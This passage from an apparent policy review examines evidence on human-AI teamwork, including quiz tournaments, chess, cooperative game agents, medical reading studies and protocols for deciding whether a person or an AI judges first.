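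The first type of question, the tossup, tests delegation. A moderator reads out clues that go from hard to easy, and any player, human or AI, can interrupt with an answer. A right answer earns 10 points. A wrong interruption loses 5 points and bars the whole team from answering that question. The AI can answer without anyone's approval, so a team that leaves it active has delegated to it. A team can mute the AI before any tossup, which silences it on tossups for the rest of the game. One AI interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ, and the players immediately asked to mute the AI.

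A team that answers a tossup correctly gets a three-part bonus question, which tests adoption. For each part, the players first confer and give an answer without help. They then see an answer, a confidence score and a short explanation from each of their two AIs, including any they have muted. They can keep their answer, take an AI's answer or give a new one, and only this final answer counts. For example, one team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table and said nitrogen. One AI reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence, and the team rightly kept its answer.

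### When to mute

Teams made 387 delegation decisions in the tournaments and muted an AI in about 150 of them. They had some reason to do so, since the AIs were wrong in 29.4% of their interruptions and the humans in only 20.0%. But a wrong interruption loses half as many points as a right answer gains. Counting only those points, an AI that is right more than a third of the time is worth keeping if nobody else on the team would have answered. Muting helps when the AI is less accurate than that, or when it takes questions away from teammates who know the answer.

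Gor and colleagues estimated how many tossup points each team would have scored with its AIs active throughout. Eight of the nine teams did better by muting. They captured 79% of the gain possible with advance knowledge of every question and AI answer. The ninth, a strong team, muted too much. Teams mostly decided whether to mute an AI based on its recent accuracy. They muted up to 30% more on topics where the AIs were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning, and let the AIs answer on literature and military history, where they were strong. The estimate leaves out the effect on bonus questions and cannot show whether a teammate would have answered correctly after an AI's early mistake.

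Teams timed their muting badly. Only 9% of mutings came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. The early ones came an average of 9.8 questions too soon in a 20-question game. The paper also states that the average muting came 3.4 questions too early. That does not fit these figures, because the early mutings could shift the average by at most 1.8 questions.

The 9% is less bad than it sounds, because nobody can identify the best moment except in hindsight, and a team has to see an AI fail before it has grounds for muting it. A team that mutes the AI two questions late still avoids its errors on the remaining questions, so it can keep most of the gain.

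Muting the AI too early is the more worrying mistake for an agency. An employee who turns a system off after one embarrassing error stops collecting evidence about it, and may never find out that it was usually right. The agency could keep the system running in the background and later show staff how it would have performed.

### When to adopt

The 1,440 bonus decisions show a large improvement from the first answer to the last.

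| Answer | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of its two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better of its two AIs on each question | 77.6% |
| At least one of the team and the two AIs | 81.2% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The final answers were even slightly better than the fourth row, because teams sometimes found an answer that neither they nor the AIs had given at first. An AI's explanation could mention the right answer even when the AI had chosen another.

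This looks like synergy, which is unusual when the AI is the better judge. It arose partly because the quiz players had no first answer, or were unsure of it, in 50.7% of cases. They then adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. Overconfidence, which held back the fact-checkers, matters less when people have no firm answer of their own.

The comparison with the first answers probably exaggerates what the AIs contributed. Those answers earned no points, so players had less reason to work at them, and players discussed the question again before giving a final answer. Gor and colleagues had no group that discussed each question twice without AI. The comparison with a randomly picked AI is also unrealistic, because an agency wouldn't consider picking one at random. The agents' accuracy on the tournament's questions ranged from 30% to 80%, so an agency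 that found the best agent and always followed it might have come close to 81.7%.

Teams rarely misjudged when to rely on the AIs. They under-relied on them in 3.9% of opportunities and over-relied on them in 1.7%. The 3.9% figure includes only teams that kept their own wrong answer, not those that missed the right answer by switching to the wrong one of their two AIs. The exact rates are also uncertain because the paper's table bases them on 998 and 666 cases, which together exceed the 1,440 decisions in the data.

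Although the average was low, confident teams missed 16.9% of the opportunities to correct a wrong answer, compared with 1.1% for unsure teams. An agency whose staff usually have a firm view before seeing the AI's answer should expect a result closer to 16.9%, or worse, as in the four clinical studies that found no synergy.

Teams' skill at the quiz did not predict how well they used the AIs. At least one strong team relied on the AIs too little and at least one weak team relied on them too much, while middling teams came closest to the right amount.

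### When one AI agrees with a wrong answer

Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, with teams keeping their wrong answer in 20 of 31 cases. The sample is small, but these cases account for about half of all the under-reliance in the tournament. Confident teams kept the wrong answer in 17 of 21 cases and unsure teams in 3 of 10.

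Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the same table suggests that the players were following a sensible rule. Its counts imply that when the AIs disagreed and one of them supported the team, the team was right at least 183 times. Always switching to the dissenting AI would therefore have gained 31 correct answers and lost at least 183. The players had no way to recognise those 31 cases, and could not have identified them by counting votes.

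Teams gave up a right answer in 12.9% of the 62 cases where neither AI supported it, compared with 0.5% of cases where at least one did.

Agreement between two AI systems is strong evidence that an answer is right only if the systems tend to make different mistakes. Six of the eight AI teammates used at least one of OpenAI's GPT models on the bonus questions, so some of their agreement may have reflected shared errors. If these results lead an agency to buy a second AI system for a second opinion, it should check how often the two systems are wrong together before telling staff to trust their agreement.

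### Confidence scores and explanations

One of the researchers, an experienced quiz player, watched the recordings and noted what each team relied on when it revised an answer. The table covers the 682 revisions in which the team had a real choice and at least one available answer was right. The case counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| What the team went by | Cases | Final answer correct |
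|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two AIs | 375 | 100% |
| The players' own knowledge | 231 | 90.9% |
| An AI's explanation | 30 | 83.3% |
| No clear reason | 22 | 50.0% |
| An AI's reputation | 13 | 69.2% |
| An AI's confidence score | 11 | 54.5% |

The 100% figure is partly due to the selection, which excludes every case in which the team and both AIs were all wrong. Players could often recognise the right answer even when they could not produce it themselves. This ability is more informative than the 100% figure, and it is a good reason to keep a person in the decision.

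The confidence scores were little better than chance at settling disagreements, although the result for teams that followed them comes from only 11 cases. The result is still plausible, because the developers produced the scores in different ways. One agent used a single model's stated confidence, while others passed the question through several models and then adjusted the score. A 93% from one agent was therefore not on the same scale as an 87% from another. Each score could have been useful for judging a single agent but not for choosing between two.

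The explanations contained better clues, but players did not always use them. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation, such as its length, whether it contained quotation marks and how coherent its reasoning was. They then tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI was right and, separately, which of the two AIs the players chose.

The best predictor of a right answer was whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question, which separated right answers from wrong ones with 76% accuracy. Coherent reasoning did so with 72% accuracy. The players' choices followed more superficial features. The presence of quotation marks predicted their choices with 70% accuracy, compared with 66% for similarity in meaning to the question and 63% for words shared with it. Citing specific clues from the question as evidence was the only feature among the leading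 predictors of both right answers and the players' choices. In one case, an AI agreed with the players at 95% confidence and another disagreed at 80%. The players switched to the second AI's answer because they trusted its citation more, and it was right.

The contrast is less clear than it appears from these figures. GPT-4o rated understanding and coherence, and a model that has the answer may give a higher understanding rating to an explanation that reaches it. Players did not have these ratings during a match. With 57 features, a few would also pass the usual significance test by chance.

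### Learning to choose between the AIs

When their AIs disagreed, players' success rate at picking the right answer rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. Players also became more likely to adopt a right answer when one was available, especially on the hardest questions. Gor and colleagues conclude that the players learned to tell good AI answers from bad ones, since people who chose blindly would have stayed near 50%.

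Some of this improvement may have causes other than learning. Every team played in the early league rounds, but the later rounds were knockout matches, so weaker teams dropped out. The organisers also changed the draft for the playoffs to give the remaining teams better access to the AIs they preferred. Each game had its own theme, so the questions on which the AIs disagreed differed from round to round. Measuring learning alone would require following the same teams with the same AIs on equally difficult questions. The sessions also lasted only about two hours, too short to show whether people become complacent with an AI that is usually right.

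### Five design principles and their support

Gor and colleagues draw five design principles from the tournament. They did not test any of them by comparing versions of the game with and without it, so the results can at most make the principles plausible.

The first is to give users finer control over the AI than an on/off switch, for example by topic or difficulty. The players had only a switch, but because each game had a theme, they could already mute an AI on music and leave it active on literature, and they did so to good effect. But they were poor at timing their use of the switch, and finer controls would give them more decisions to time.

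A second principle is to put different models' confidence scores on a common scale, which makes sense for any agency with more than one model. But the tournament cannot show whether players would have used better scores well.

The paper also recommends showing users where the AI has succeeded and failed so far. This is consistent with the finding that players improved and made reasonable draft choices by watching the AIs. But no team received a summary of an AI's record, so we can only guess whether one would help.

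The most doubtful recommendation is to target under-reliance by pointing out when the AI is confident in a field where the user is weak. Under-reliance was the more common error, but the AIs in this setting were better than the players. AIs did clearly better on 45% of the bonus questions and humans on only 11%. With a weaker AI, the same prompts would encourage people to abandon right answers. The prompts would also depend on confidence scores, which were a poor guide for the players.

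Finally, Gor and colleagues advise developers to base explanations on evidence from the question. Explanations that cited specific clues were associated with a 12% increase in teams giving up wrong answers. But the researchers did not assign explanations at random, so they may have come from better agents or accompanied easier questions. A well-chosen quotation could also make a wrong answer just as persuasive.

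The choice of questions limits how widely all five principles apply. The question writers deliberately targeted known weaknesses of AI systems and of people, which made disagreements more common and muting more valuable than they would be in ordinary work. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes, so teams would gain less from muting and lose more by trusting their own first answers. Statistical tests on nine teams may also make the results seem more certain than they are, because decisions by the same team tend to be similar.

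### A human posing as an AI

People who steer a vehicle together have to respond to whatever their partner does, whereas a quiz team can ignore a bad suggestion. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) studied teams of three who flew a virtual spacecraft through a series of rings. One member controlled left and right, another up and down, and the third the speed, and each had a different view. In 10 teams, all three were participants. In the other 12, two participants flew with an experimenter who knew the task well, spoke in a disguised voice and was introduced as "Alice", a state-of-the-art AI.

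The all-human teams passed through significantly more rings, although their third member was a beginner and Alice was an expert. The teams did about equally well on the largest rings, but the all-human teams did better on the medium and small ones. Participants who flew with Alice pressed their controls more often than those in all-human teams, while Alice acted about as often as the human in the same role. These participants also talked less and had wider pupils, a sign of arousal.

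Qin and colleagues conclude that the presence of an apparent AI disrupted the teams. They may be right, which would mean that a label alone can harm coordination. But the two kinds of team differed in other ways. The researchers ran them in separate phases with different participants. Alice used an ordinary monitor instead of a headset and had been trained to behave consistently, which may have made her less responsive than a human partner who was learning with the others. The researchers also excluded 13 of the 23 all-human teams, because of technical faults or missed sessions, but only one of the 13 teams with Alice. The remaining teams may not have been comparable.

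Participants rated Alice as less helpful than a human in the first session. By the third, they rated the two about equally and trusted Alice more, but the gap in performance did not close. An agency that judges an AI system by how much staff trust it could therefore miss a lasting loss of performance.

### Freestyle chess

Freestyle chess lets players consult computers as much as they like, and a 2005 tournament made the format famous. *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (ChessBase, 2005) reports that two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three computers to beat teams of strong grandmasters. Powerful hardware did not guarantee success. *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (ChessBase) reports that two versions of Hydra, a machine with 16 or 32 processors, failed to get past the main tournament.

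The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They picked about three candidate moves, from their own experience or because their chess programs agreed on them. Each player then examined different lines of play, and they compared the promising lines across programs, mainly Shredder and Fritz. They knew how each program tended to judge certain kinds of position, and they sometimes overruled all the programs. In the game that decided the final, against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, they rejected the move that almost every program ranked first, because another move would force his queen to a worse square.

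This is the most skilled kind of adoption, and the quiz players lacked the time and the knowledge of their AIs to do the same. But the opening also helped the amateurs, since Stephen had tested it in hundreds of computer games and Dobrov did not expect it. We cannot tell from their own account how much of their success came from preparation and how much from the way they chose moves. They also admitted that they often ran out of time in very complex positions.

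Computers alone soon became competitive. Nickel (2007), in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, reports that a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first among 112 participants in the qualifying event of June 2007. It came only sixth in the finals. Vasik Rajlich won the finals with his wife Iweta, an international master and an expert on one of the openings, according to Nickel (2007) in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*.

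*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* made a broader comparison, using Stockfish 4, a strong chess program from 2013, to judge 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle teams achieved 42 of the 50 best scores for choosing the same move as Stockfish, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. Counting matching moves may favour teams that consulted several programs, since a move that several programs prefer is likely to be Stockfish's choice too. Even in these early years, the evidence that people improved on the best programs therefore depends on the measure. Chess programs have become much stronger since, so the victory of 2005 is poor evidence for keeping a person in the decision today.

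### Partners that learned from copies of themselves

Chess programs give advice, and the players decide. In cooperative games such as Hanabi and Overcooked, the AI makes its own moves, and neither partner can overrule the other. Developers usually train such an AI through self-play, in which it plays huge numbers of games with copies of itself. This can produce conventions that work perfectly between copies but that no other partner understands.

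Hanabi is a card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They give each other a limited number of hints, and a team can score up to 25 points. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), learning agents did well with copies of themselves but scored barely more than zero with agents from separate training runs. Researchers then developed Other-Play, a training method meant to prevent private conventions. In earlier studies, agents trained this way averaged 22.5 points with unfamiliar AI partners but only 15.8 with people.

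In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, which follows handwritten rules. The participants did not know which was which. Their scores with the two partners did not differ significantly, but they clearly preferred SmartBot and found it easier to understand and trust.

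A larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), tested eight agents with 241 people, with partly different results. Some of the highest ratings for teamwork went to agents trained by off-belief learning, which in its basic form makes an agent act on the facts of the game without assuming any conventions. People can therefore like a learned partner as much as a rule-based one. When an agent that moved at random was excluded, the ratings correlated only weakly with the team's score (0.20), and no other measure of the agents' behaviour had a correlation above 0.33.

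Visible blunders went with much lower teamwork scores. A one-percentage-point increase in how often an agent discarded a card it knew to be playable went with a 9-point drop on a 35-point scale. The quiz team reacted similarly to "Willy Wonka". An AI can lose people's cooperation through a few absurd-looking errors, even if its overall record is good. Staff who see such an error may turn the system off early, so an agency that wants them to rely on it should look for absurd errors as well as frequent ones.

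Overcooked adds the problem of adapting to a partner during the task. Two cooks share a small kitchen and have to prepare and deliver soups without getting in each other's way. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) compared agents trained by self-play with agents trained to work with a simple model of human play. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but much worse than the other agents when paired with the human model. They also did worse with real people, though the difference was smaller. The other agents did better mainly by adapting to what their partner did.

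Later researchers tried to prepare agents for a wider range of partners. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent trained with partners that followed deliberately different conventions, then worked with people. Its teams scored higher than the average for people paired with an expert human, but this was a narrow success, tested with 25 people in one kitchen. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes how agents from the 2019 work stall when a person does something unexpected, such as putting plates on several counters. The agents stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion, even though they can carry out every step of the recipe.

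The newest agents cope better with unfamiliar people and kitchens. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, first trained a group of agents in many computer-generated kitchens. They then trained a new agent to work with all of them and to predict what would happen next, which requires it to anticipate its partner. When 73 people played with the new agent in two kitchens it had never seen, it scored higher than agents trained with five other methods, even though four of those agents had trained in the same two kitchens. Participants also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. They played only one short game with each agent per kitchen, so the study covers first encounters, not how people and agents would adjust to each other over months of working together.

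## Choosing who judges first

In the quiz tournament, teams had to answer each bonus question themselves before the AIs' suggestions appeared. An agency also has to decide who goes first whenever a person and an AI both judge a case. Cabitza and colleagues compared their five families of protocols on four kinds of medical cases.

### Five orders for one request

Suppose a claimant asks for an advance, and the agency has to approve or refuse it. Without AI, which Cabitza and colleagues call foreclosure, the request costs one reading:

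1. An officer reads the file.
2. The officer decides.

The AI-first order, or traditional support, also costs one reading:

1. The AI assesses the file.
2. An officer reads the file with the AI's recommendation beside it.
3. The officer decides.

The third family, inhibition, covers any design that makes it harder to follow the AI without thinking. Cabitza and colleagues tested its simplest form, the human-first order:

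1. An officer reads the file and records a decision.
2. The system reveals the AI's recommendation.
3. The officer keeps or changes the decision.

They count this as two judgments, although a second look at a familiar file should take less time than the first.

The displaced protocol keeps the AI's answer from the officer altogether. It costs one reading for every request and another for each disagreement:

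1. An officer reads the file and records a decision, while the AI assesses the file separately.
2. If they agree, the decision stands.
3. If they disagree, a second officer reads the file without seeing either answer, and that officer's decision is final.

Replacement costs no staff time on the individual request:

1. The AI assesses the file.
2. The system issues the AI's decision.

### Four medical studies

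The table shows the accuracy of each order in the four studies.

| | Knee MRI | Heart traces (ECG) | Spinal X-rays | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 radiologists | 44 medical professionals | 16 orthopaedists | 256 specialists and trainees |
| Cases | 240 | 20 | 18 | Up to 90 |
| Orders people worked under | Both, on half the scans each | AI-first or human-first | Human-first | Human-first |
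| No AI | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI-first | 84% | **82%** | not tested | not tested |
| Human-first | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Displaced (simulated) | **87%** | 63% | **89%** | **85%** |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |

The displaced protocol ranked first in three studies, but no participants actually used it. The researchers simulated it from the answers that participants had recorded before seeing the AI's advice. A program picked a case and a participant at random and compared the participant's answer with the AI's. If the two differed, it used a second participant's answer.

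The paper reports the displaced protocol's lead as statistically significant for MRI and endoscopy. But it calculates the protocol's margin of error from the number of simulation runs, so a longer simulation would shrink the margin even with no more radiologists or scans. On X-rays, the one-point lead over human-first was not significant even by this measure. The endoscopy result is also hard to compare with full automation, because the paper gives the AI's accuracy as 80%, 82% and 84% in different places.

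Two studies compared AI-first and human-first orders, and people did better under AI-first, by 7 points on MRI and 16 on ECG. In both studies, they also did better than the AI alone under AI-first, but worse than it under human-first. This is surprising if the main danger is that people defer to the AI. But the radiologists in the MRI study judged different scans under each order, and one set may have been easier. The ECG study compared two groups of people on only 20 traces and does not report how accurate the AI-first group was without help, so stronger readers in that group could account for some of the 16 points.

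### What the second reader contributes

The displaced protocol gets a yes-or-no case right when at least two of its three judges are right. If people are right with probability H and the AI with probability A, and their errors are independent, its accuracy is:

H × A + (1 − H) × A × H + H × (1 − A) × H

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where one of them is wrong and the second person sides with the one who is right. For the MRI study, with H = 0.76 and A = 0.80, the formula gives 87%, the same as the simulation.

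If a third radiologist replaces the AI, so that A is also 0.76, the estimated accuracy is 85.5%. By this estimate, about 9.5 of the 11 points gained over a single radiologist come from having three judges, and only 1.5 from the AI being slightly more accurate than a person. On the X-rays, three orthopaedists would do as well as two and the AI. In these studies, the AI mainly saves staff time. Three radiologists would need about 236 readings per 100 scans, because two would read every scan and a third would settle disagreements. With the AI, about 132 are enough.

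An agency could separate the two effects by randomly assigning files to three procedures. The first is the displaced protocol, and the second is the same protocol with a person in the AI's place. In the third, a second officer rereads as many files as under the displaced protocol, but chosen at random, and makes the final decision on them. If all officers are equally good, random rereading should not improve accuracy, since it replaces one officer's answer with another's. Any advantage of the displaced protocol over random rereading would come from the AI picking out the right files to reread.

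These calculations depend on the judges making mistakes on different cases. The benefits officer is right on 80 requests in 100, and the AI is right on 85. They disagree on 25 requests and are both right on 70 of the others. If a second officer is right on 80% of the disputed requests, the displaced protocol gets 90 right. But the first officer was right on only 10 of those 25. If the second officer finds the same requests difficult and also gets 10 right, the total is 80, five fewer than the AI alone.

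In the MRI study, the second radiologist was right on roughly 78% of the disputed scans, so these were no harder than the rest. This may be because the AI was simulated. If its errors were unrelated to a scan's difficulty, many disputed scans would have been easy for a radiologist. A real model and a real officer are more likely to have trouble with the same files.

Even with independent errors, the displaced protocol is not always better than automation. It overrules the AI only when two people independently disagree with it, so it helps only if two people who agree are right more often than the AI. Two readers who are each right 76% of the time are right 91% of the time when they agree. For the ECG readers, who were each right 54% of the time, the figure is only 58%, which explains why the displaced protocol did worse than an AI with 70% accuracy.

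Cabitza and colleagues also offer formulas for predicting the best order from people's accuracy, the AI's accuracy and how well people judge when to follow the AI. The formulas correctly predicted the best order in all four studies, but their inputs came from those same studies. Their accuracy predictions were much less accurate for some of the losing orders. For human-first X-ray reading they predicted 77%, while the orthopaedists reached 88%. The AI-first formula also assumes that people who see the AI's advice do at least as well as the AI, which the meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues contradict, so the formula is not a good enough reason for an agency to choose AI-first.

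### Two kinds of anchoring

Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer one encounters. When the AI judges first, that answer is the AI's, and an officer may read the file mainly for evidence that supports it. When the officer judges first, the answer is the officer's own, and changing it means reopening a finished task and admitting a mistake.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found signs of both among professionals. They had 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment immediately, and eight saw it only after recording provisional answers. The AI marked a finding with a red triangle when its confidence reached 60%.

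Comparing findings just above and just below that threshold reveals anchoring, because they should be almost equally likely to be present. Radiologists who saw the AI's assessment from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who answered before seeing it reported 25% and 40%. Across all flagged findings, the AI-first group reported 71% and the human-first group 65%. The gap almost disappeared for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists looked at these more carefully whatever the AI indicated.

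The radiologists who answered first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, equivalent to 5% of the findings on which the AI disagreed with them. They found the AI useful on 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group.

Neither order was clearly more accurate. The AI-first group was right on 91% of findings and the human-first group on 90%, while the AI alone reached 94%. These figures are not very informative, because only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%. The results for findings on which experts usually agree are more informative. On those, the AI-first group was more accurate than the human-first group when the AI was right (96% versus 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% versus 66%).

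Asking for a provisional answer did not take more time. Both groups averaged just over three minutes per image, so counting human-first as two full judgments overstates the time it takes. One reason is that the radiologists often spent little time on the AI's assessment. Staff at an agency that adopts this order may likewise barely read the AI advice it pays for.

The AI-first group was also more likely to want a second opinion when its members disagreed with the AI. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the human-first group. For urgent findings, the rates were 22% and 9%. These differences come from a small group in which some people never asked for a second opinion, but they suggest that staff who see a disagreement early may be more willing to get help with it.

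### Forcing people to think first

The case for having the human judge first often rests on an experiment with amateurs. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. These three designs were meant to make participants think, an approach psychologists call cognitive forcing.

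When the AI was wrong, participants who immediately saw its suggestion chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. They chose the right ingredient in 8% of these cases, compared with 27% under the forcing designs. People without any AI chose it in 49%, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

Across all questions, participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with the forcing designs and 56% without them. If they did better when the AI was wrong but hardly any better overall, they must have done somewhat worse when it was right, and the published averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67%. Forcing people to think seems to have replaced some over-reliance with under-reliance, as it did for the veterinary radiologists. That can be worthwhile where following a wrong recommendation does serious harm, but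 it will not usually raise accuracy if the AI is right most of the time.

The experiment also does not show that answering first caused the benefit, because the three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. On the full task, which included choosing a good replacement, only people who enjoy demanding mental work clearly benefited when the AI was wrong. An agency whose staff are tired or rushed may therefore gain less.

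### The same question with language models

Both experiments used systems that are now outdated. The closest thing to a replication with a language model is *From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. In the system it tested, the clinician and the AI each assess the case, and the AI then writes a synthesis that shows where they agree and disagree and comments on the differences.

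Everett and colleagues found that clinicians were 85% accurate when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when it gave its opinion second, and 75% with only conventional resources. Having the AI therefore mattered much more than the order, and a three-point difference in a trial of this size is a weak reason to prefer AI-first. The synthesis may have narrowed the gap by showing clinicians each disagreement, whereas the veterinary radiologists could easily skip disagreements.

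A person can also sway a language model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes this effect in medicine. If the model reads the officer's answer before giving its own, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. An agency that wants a second opinion should record the model's answer before showing it the officer's.

### A protocol for accountants

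The November 2026 protocol in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* is the most detailed recent version of the human-first approach. It hides the AI panel until the accountant has recorded a first estimate and confidence level. The panel then shows the model's conclusion claim by claim, with a link to each claim's source and a list of missing information. It leaves out the model's numerical confidence unless someone has tested the model's calibration on relevant cases.

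The accountant next rates their agreement with the model from 1 to 7 and writes down what evidence only one of them used and where their reasoning differs. Some versions let the accountant challenge the model and get a reply. Finally, the accountant signs a conclusion and states whether they resolved each disputed claim, accepted it with a reason or withheld the decision.

In one invented example, a loan portfolio of 1,000,000 has a 3% probability of default and a 40% loss if default occurs. The expected loss is 12,000, and the arithmetic is easy to check. But nobody has established that the scenarios behind the 3% are adequate, so the accountant records the figure and withholds a conclusion about the allowance. An ordinary form with one box for the answer would not show that the figure had been calculated but the conclusion withheld.

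The protocol's effect on behaviour is untested. The researchers checked that software could enforce the order of steps and that two coders classified 20 constructed cases similarly, but no accountants made decisions with it. Their proposed trial would not show whether the order matters either, because every participant would record an estimate first. Testing that step requires a group that sees the AI's output from the start. When people judge first, they can then ignore the AI's answer. The written questions make this harder, but busy accountants might answer them mechanically.

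### Several rounds with a limit on harm

When a person and an AI can both change their minds several times in a conversation, who speaks first matters less than whether the AI talks the person out of a right answer. *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to limit this. The person starts with a short list of possible answers, and the AI replies with its own list and a message. They continue until the person stops, and the right answer then becomes known.

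The agency sets limits on two kinds of failure. Counterfactual harm occurs when the person's list contains the right answer but the AI's list leaves it out. A complementarity failure occurs when the right answer is missing from both lists in the last round. The agency could also use other versions of these rules, such as protecting an answer only if the person has listed it twice in a row.

The AI gives each possible answer a probability and lists those above a cut-off. It uses one cut-off for answers on the person's list and another for the rest. After each failure, the system lowers the relevant cut-off so that future lists include more answers, and after each success it raises the cut-off slightly. With a 5% limit, the cut-off moves 19 times as far after a failure as after a success, which pushes the failure rate towards 5%.

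Noorani and colleagues prove that the failure rate after T cases is at most ε + (1 + η) / (ηT), where ε is the limit and η controls the size of the changes. With ε at 5% and η at 0.1, the bound is 16% after 100 cases and 6.1% after 1,000. The bound holds however people behave, even if they grow careless or start to distrust the AI.

The guarantee covers what the AI lists, not what the person decides, and the AI can meet both limits with lists too long to be useful. The 5% is a share of all cases, so if people have the right answer in half of them, the AI could drop it in 10% of those. The system also has to learn the right answer after every case, so selective labels rule out its use for most fraud decisions.

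Noorani and colleagues tested the method first in a simulated diagnosis task, where one language model played the doctor and another the assistant, and then with 50 people. The participants saw a cluttered image for one second and gave a range of three numbers for how many shapes of a certain kind it contained. They then saw the AI's list, looked again at the image for half a second and revised their guess. Across 1,000 interactions, the failure rates settled near their limits.

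The AI's lists had a strong effect on the final answers. In the version with a 5% limit on harm, participants abandoned a right answer 5.1% of the time when the AI's list included it and 35.3% when it did not. In a version with a 30% limit, they recovered a right answer they had missed in 35.8% of cases when the AI listed it and 6.4% when it did not. Some of this difference may arise because both the AI and the participants did better on easier images. The study compared stricter and looser limits but did not compare several rounds with one, so it does not show that a longer exchange improves decisions.

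### Matching the order to the task

The evidence supports the following starting points, which an agency should test on its own cases. A case may fit more than one row, and the last row is not an option where the law requires a person to decide.

| Task | Order to try | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People and the AI are about equally accurate, err on different cases, and a second reader is available | Displaced | Simulations from MRI, X-ray and endoscopy answers |
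| Staff find the task hard, the AI is clearly better, and a person must decide | AI-first | ECG study, with 20 traces |
| Following a wrong recommendation does much more harm than ignoring a right one | Human-first | Less over-reliance among amateurs and veterinary radiologists, but also less use of good advice |
| Diagnosis with a language model | Either order, with a written comparison of the two opinions | Trial with 70 clinicians, 85% against 82% |
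| Estimates with several defensible answers, as in accounting | Human-first, with written reasons for disagreement | Proposal without a behavioural test |
| A choice among listed answers, where the truth emerges soon after each case | Several rounds with limits on harm | Shape-counting study with 50 people |
| No past cases with known answers for checking the AI | No AI in the decision | Caution, since none of the other orders can be evaluated |
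| The AI is right more often than two people who agree | AI alone, with people judging a random sample | Calculation that assumes independent errors |

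## What the AI should tell the person

Whichever order an agency chooses, it has to decide what the AI should show its staff. "Transparency" covers four kinds of information that help in different ways, so calling for it does not settle the question.

| What the person sees | Example for a benefits request | What it must do to improve decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure | A 30% chance of fraud | Be lower when the AI is wrong, and lead the person to look closer |
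| Track record | The AI is right on 85% of all requests but only 72% of those from self-employed people | Pick out groups of cases in which the AI's accuracy really differs |
| Reasons for this answer | The stated rent is high for the area | Convince people more when the AI is right than when it is wrong |
| Evidence to check | The tenancy agreement, open at the page with the rent | Make the AI's mistakes quicker to find |

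A confidence figure is useful only if the person can respond to a low one, for example by ringing the claimant.

A track record is a confidence figure for a group of cases, based on past results instead of the model's own calculations. It requires knowing the correct answers to the past cases, and the group must be large for the figure to be precise. For example, if the AI was right on 16 of 20 similar requests, its true accuracy on such requests could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

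Suppose an AI is right on a share p of yes-or-no cases, and giving reasons for its answers makes people follow it more often, by c percentage points when it is right and by w points when it is wrong. Their accuracy then changes by p × c − (1 − p) × w points. If the AI is right 70% of the time and c and w are both 5, accuracy rises by 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 points. But telling people to follow the AI more often could do the same. Reasons help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if c is larger than w. With this AI, reasons lower accuracy if w is more than about 2.3 times c.

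### The MIT Solve experiment

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested written reasons on real applications to MIT Solve, a platform that runs yearly competitions for social-impact ventures. In the study, 228 evaluators (72 experts affiliated with the platform and 156 community screeners) screened 48 submissions to MIT Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. They made 3,002 decisions on whether a submission was good enough for the next stage, using a rubric with both factual and subjective criteria.

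OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each submission. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: no recommendation, a recommendation alone, or a recommendation with written reasons.

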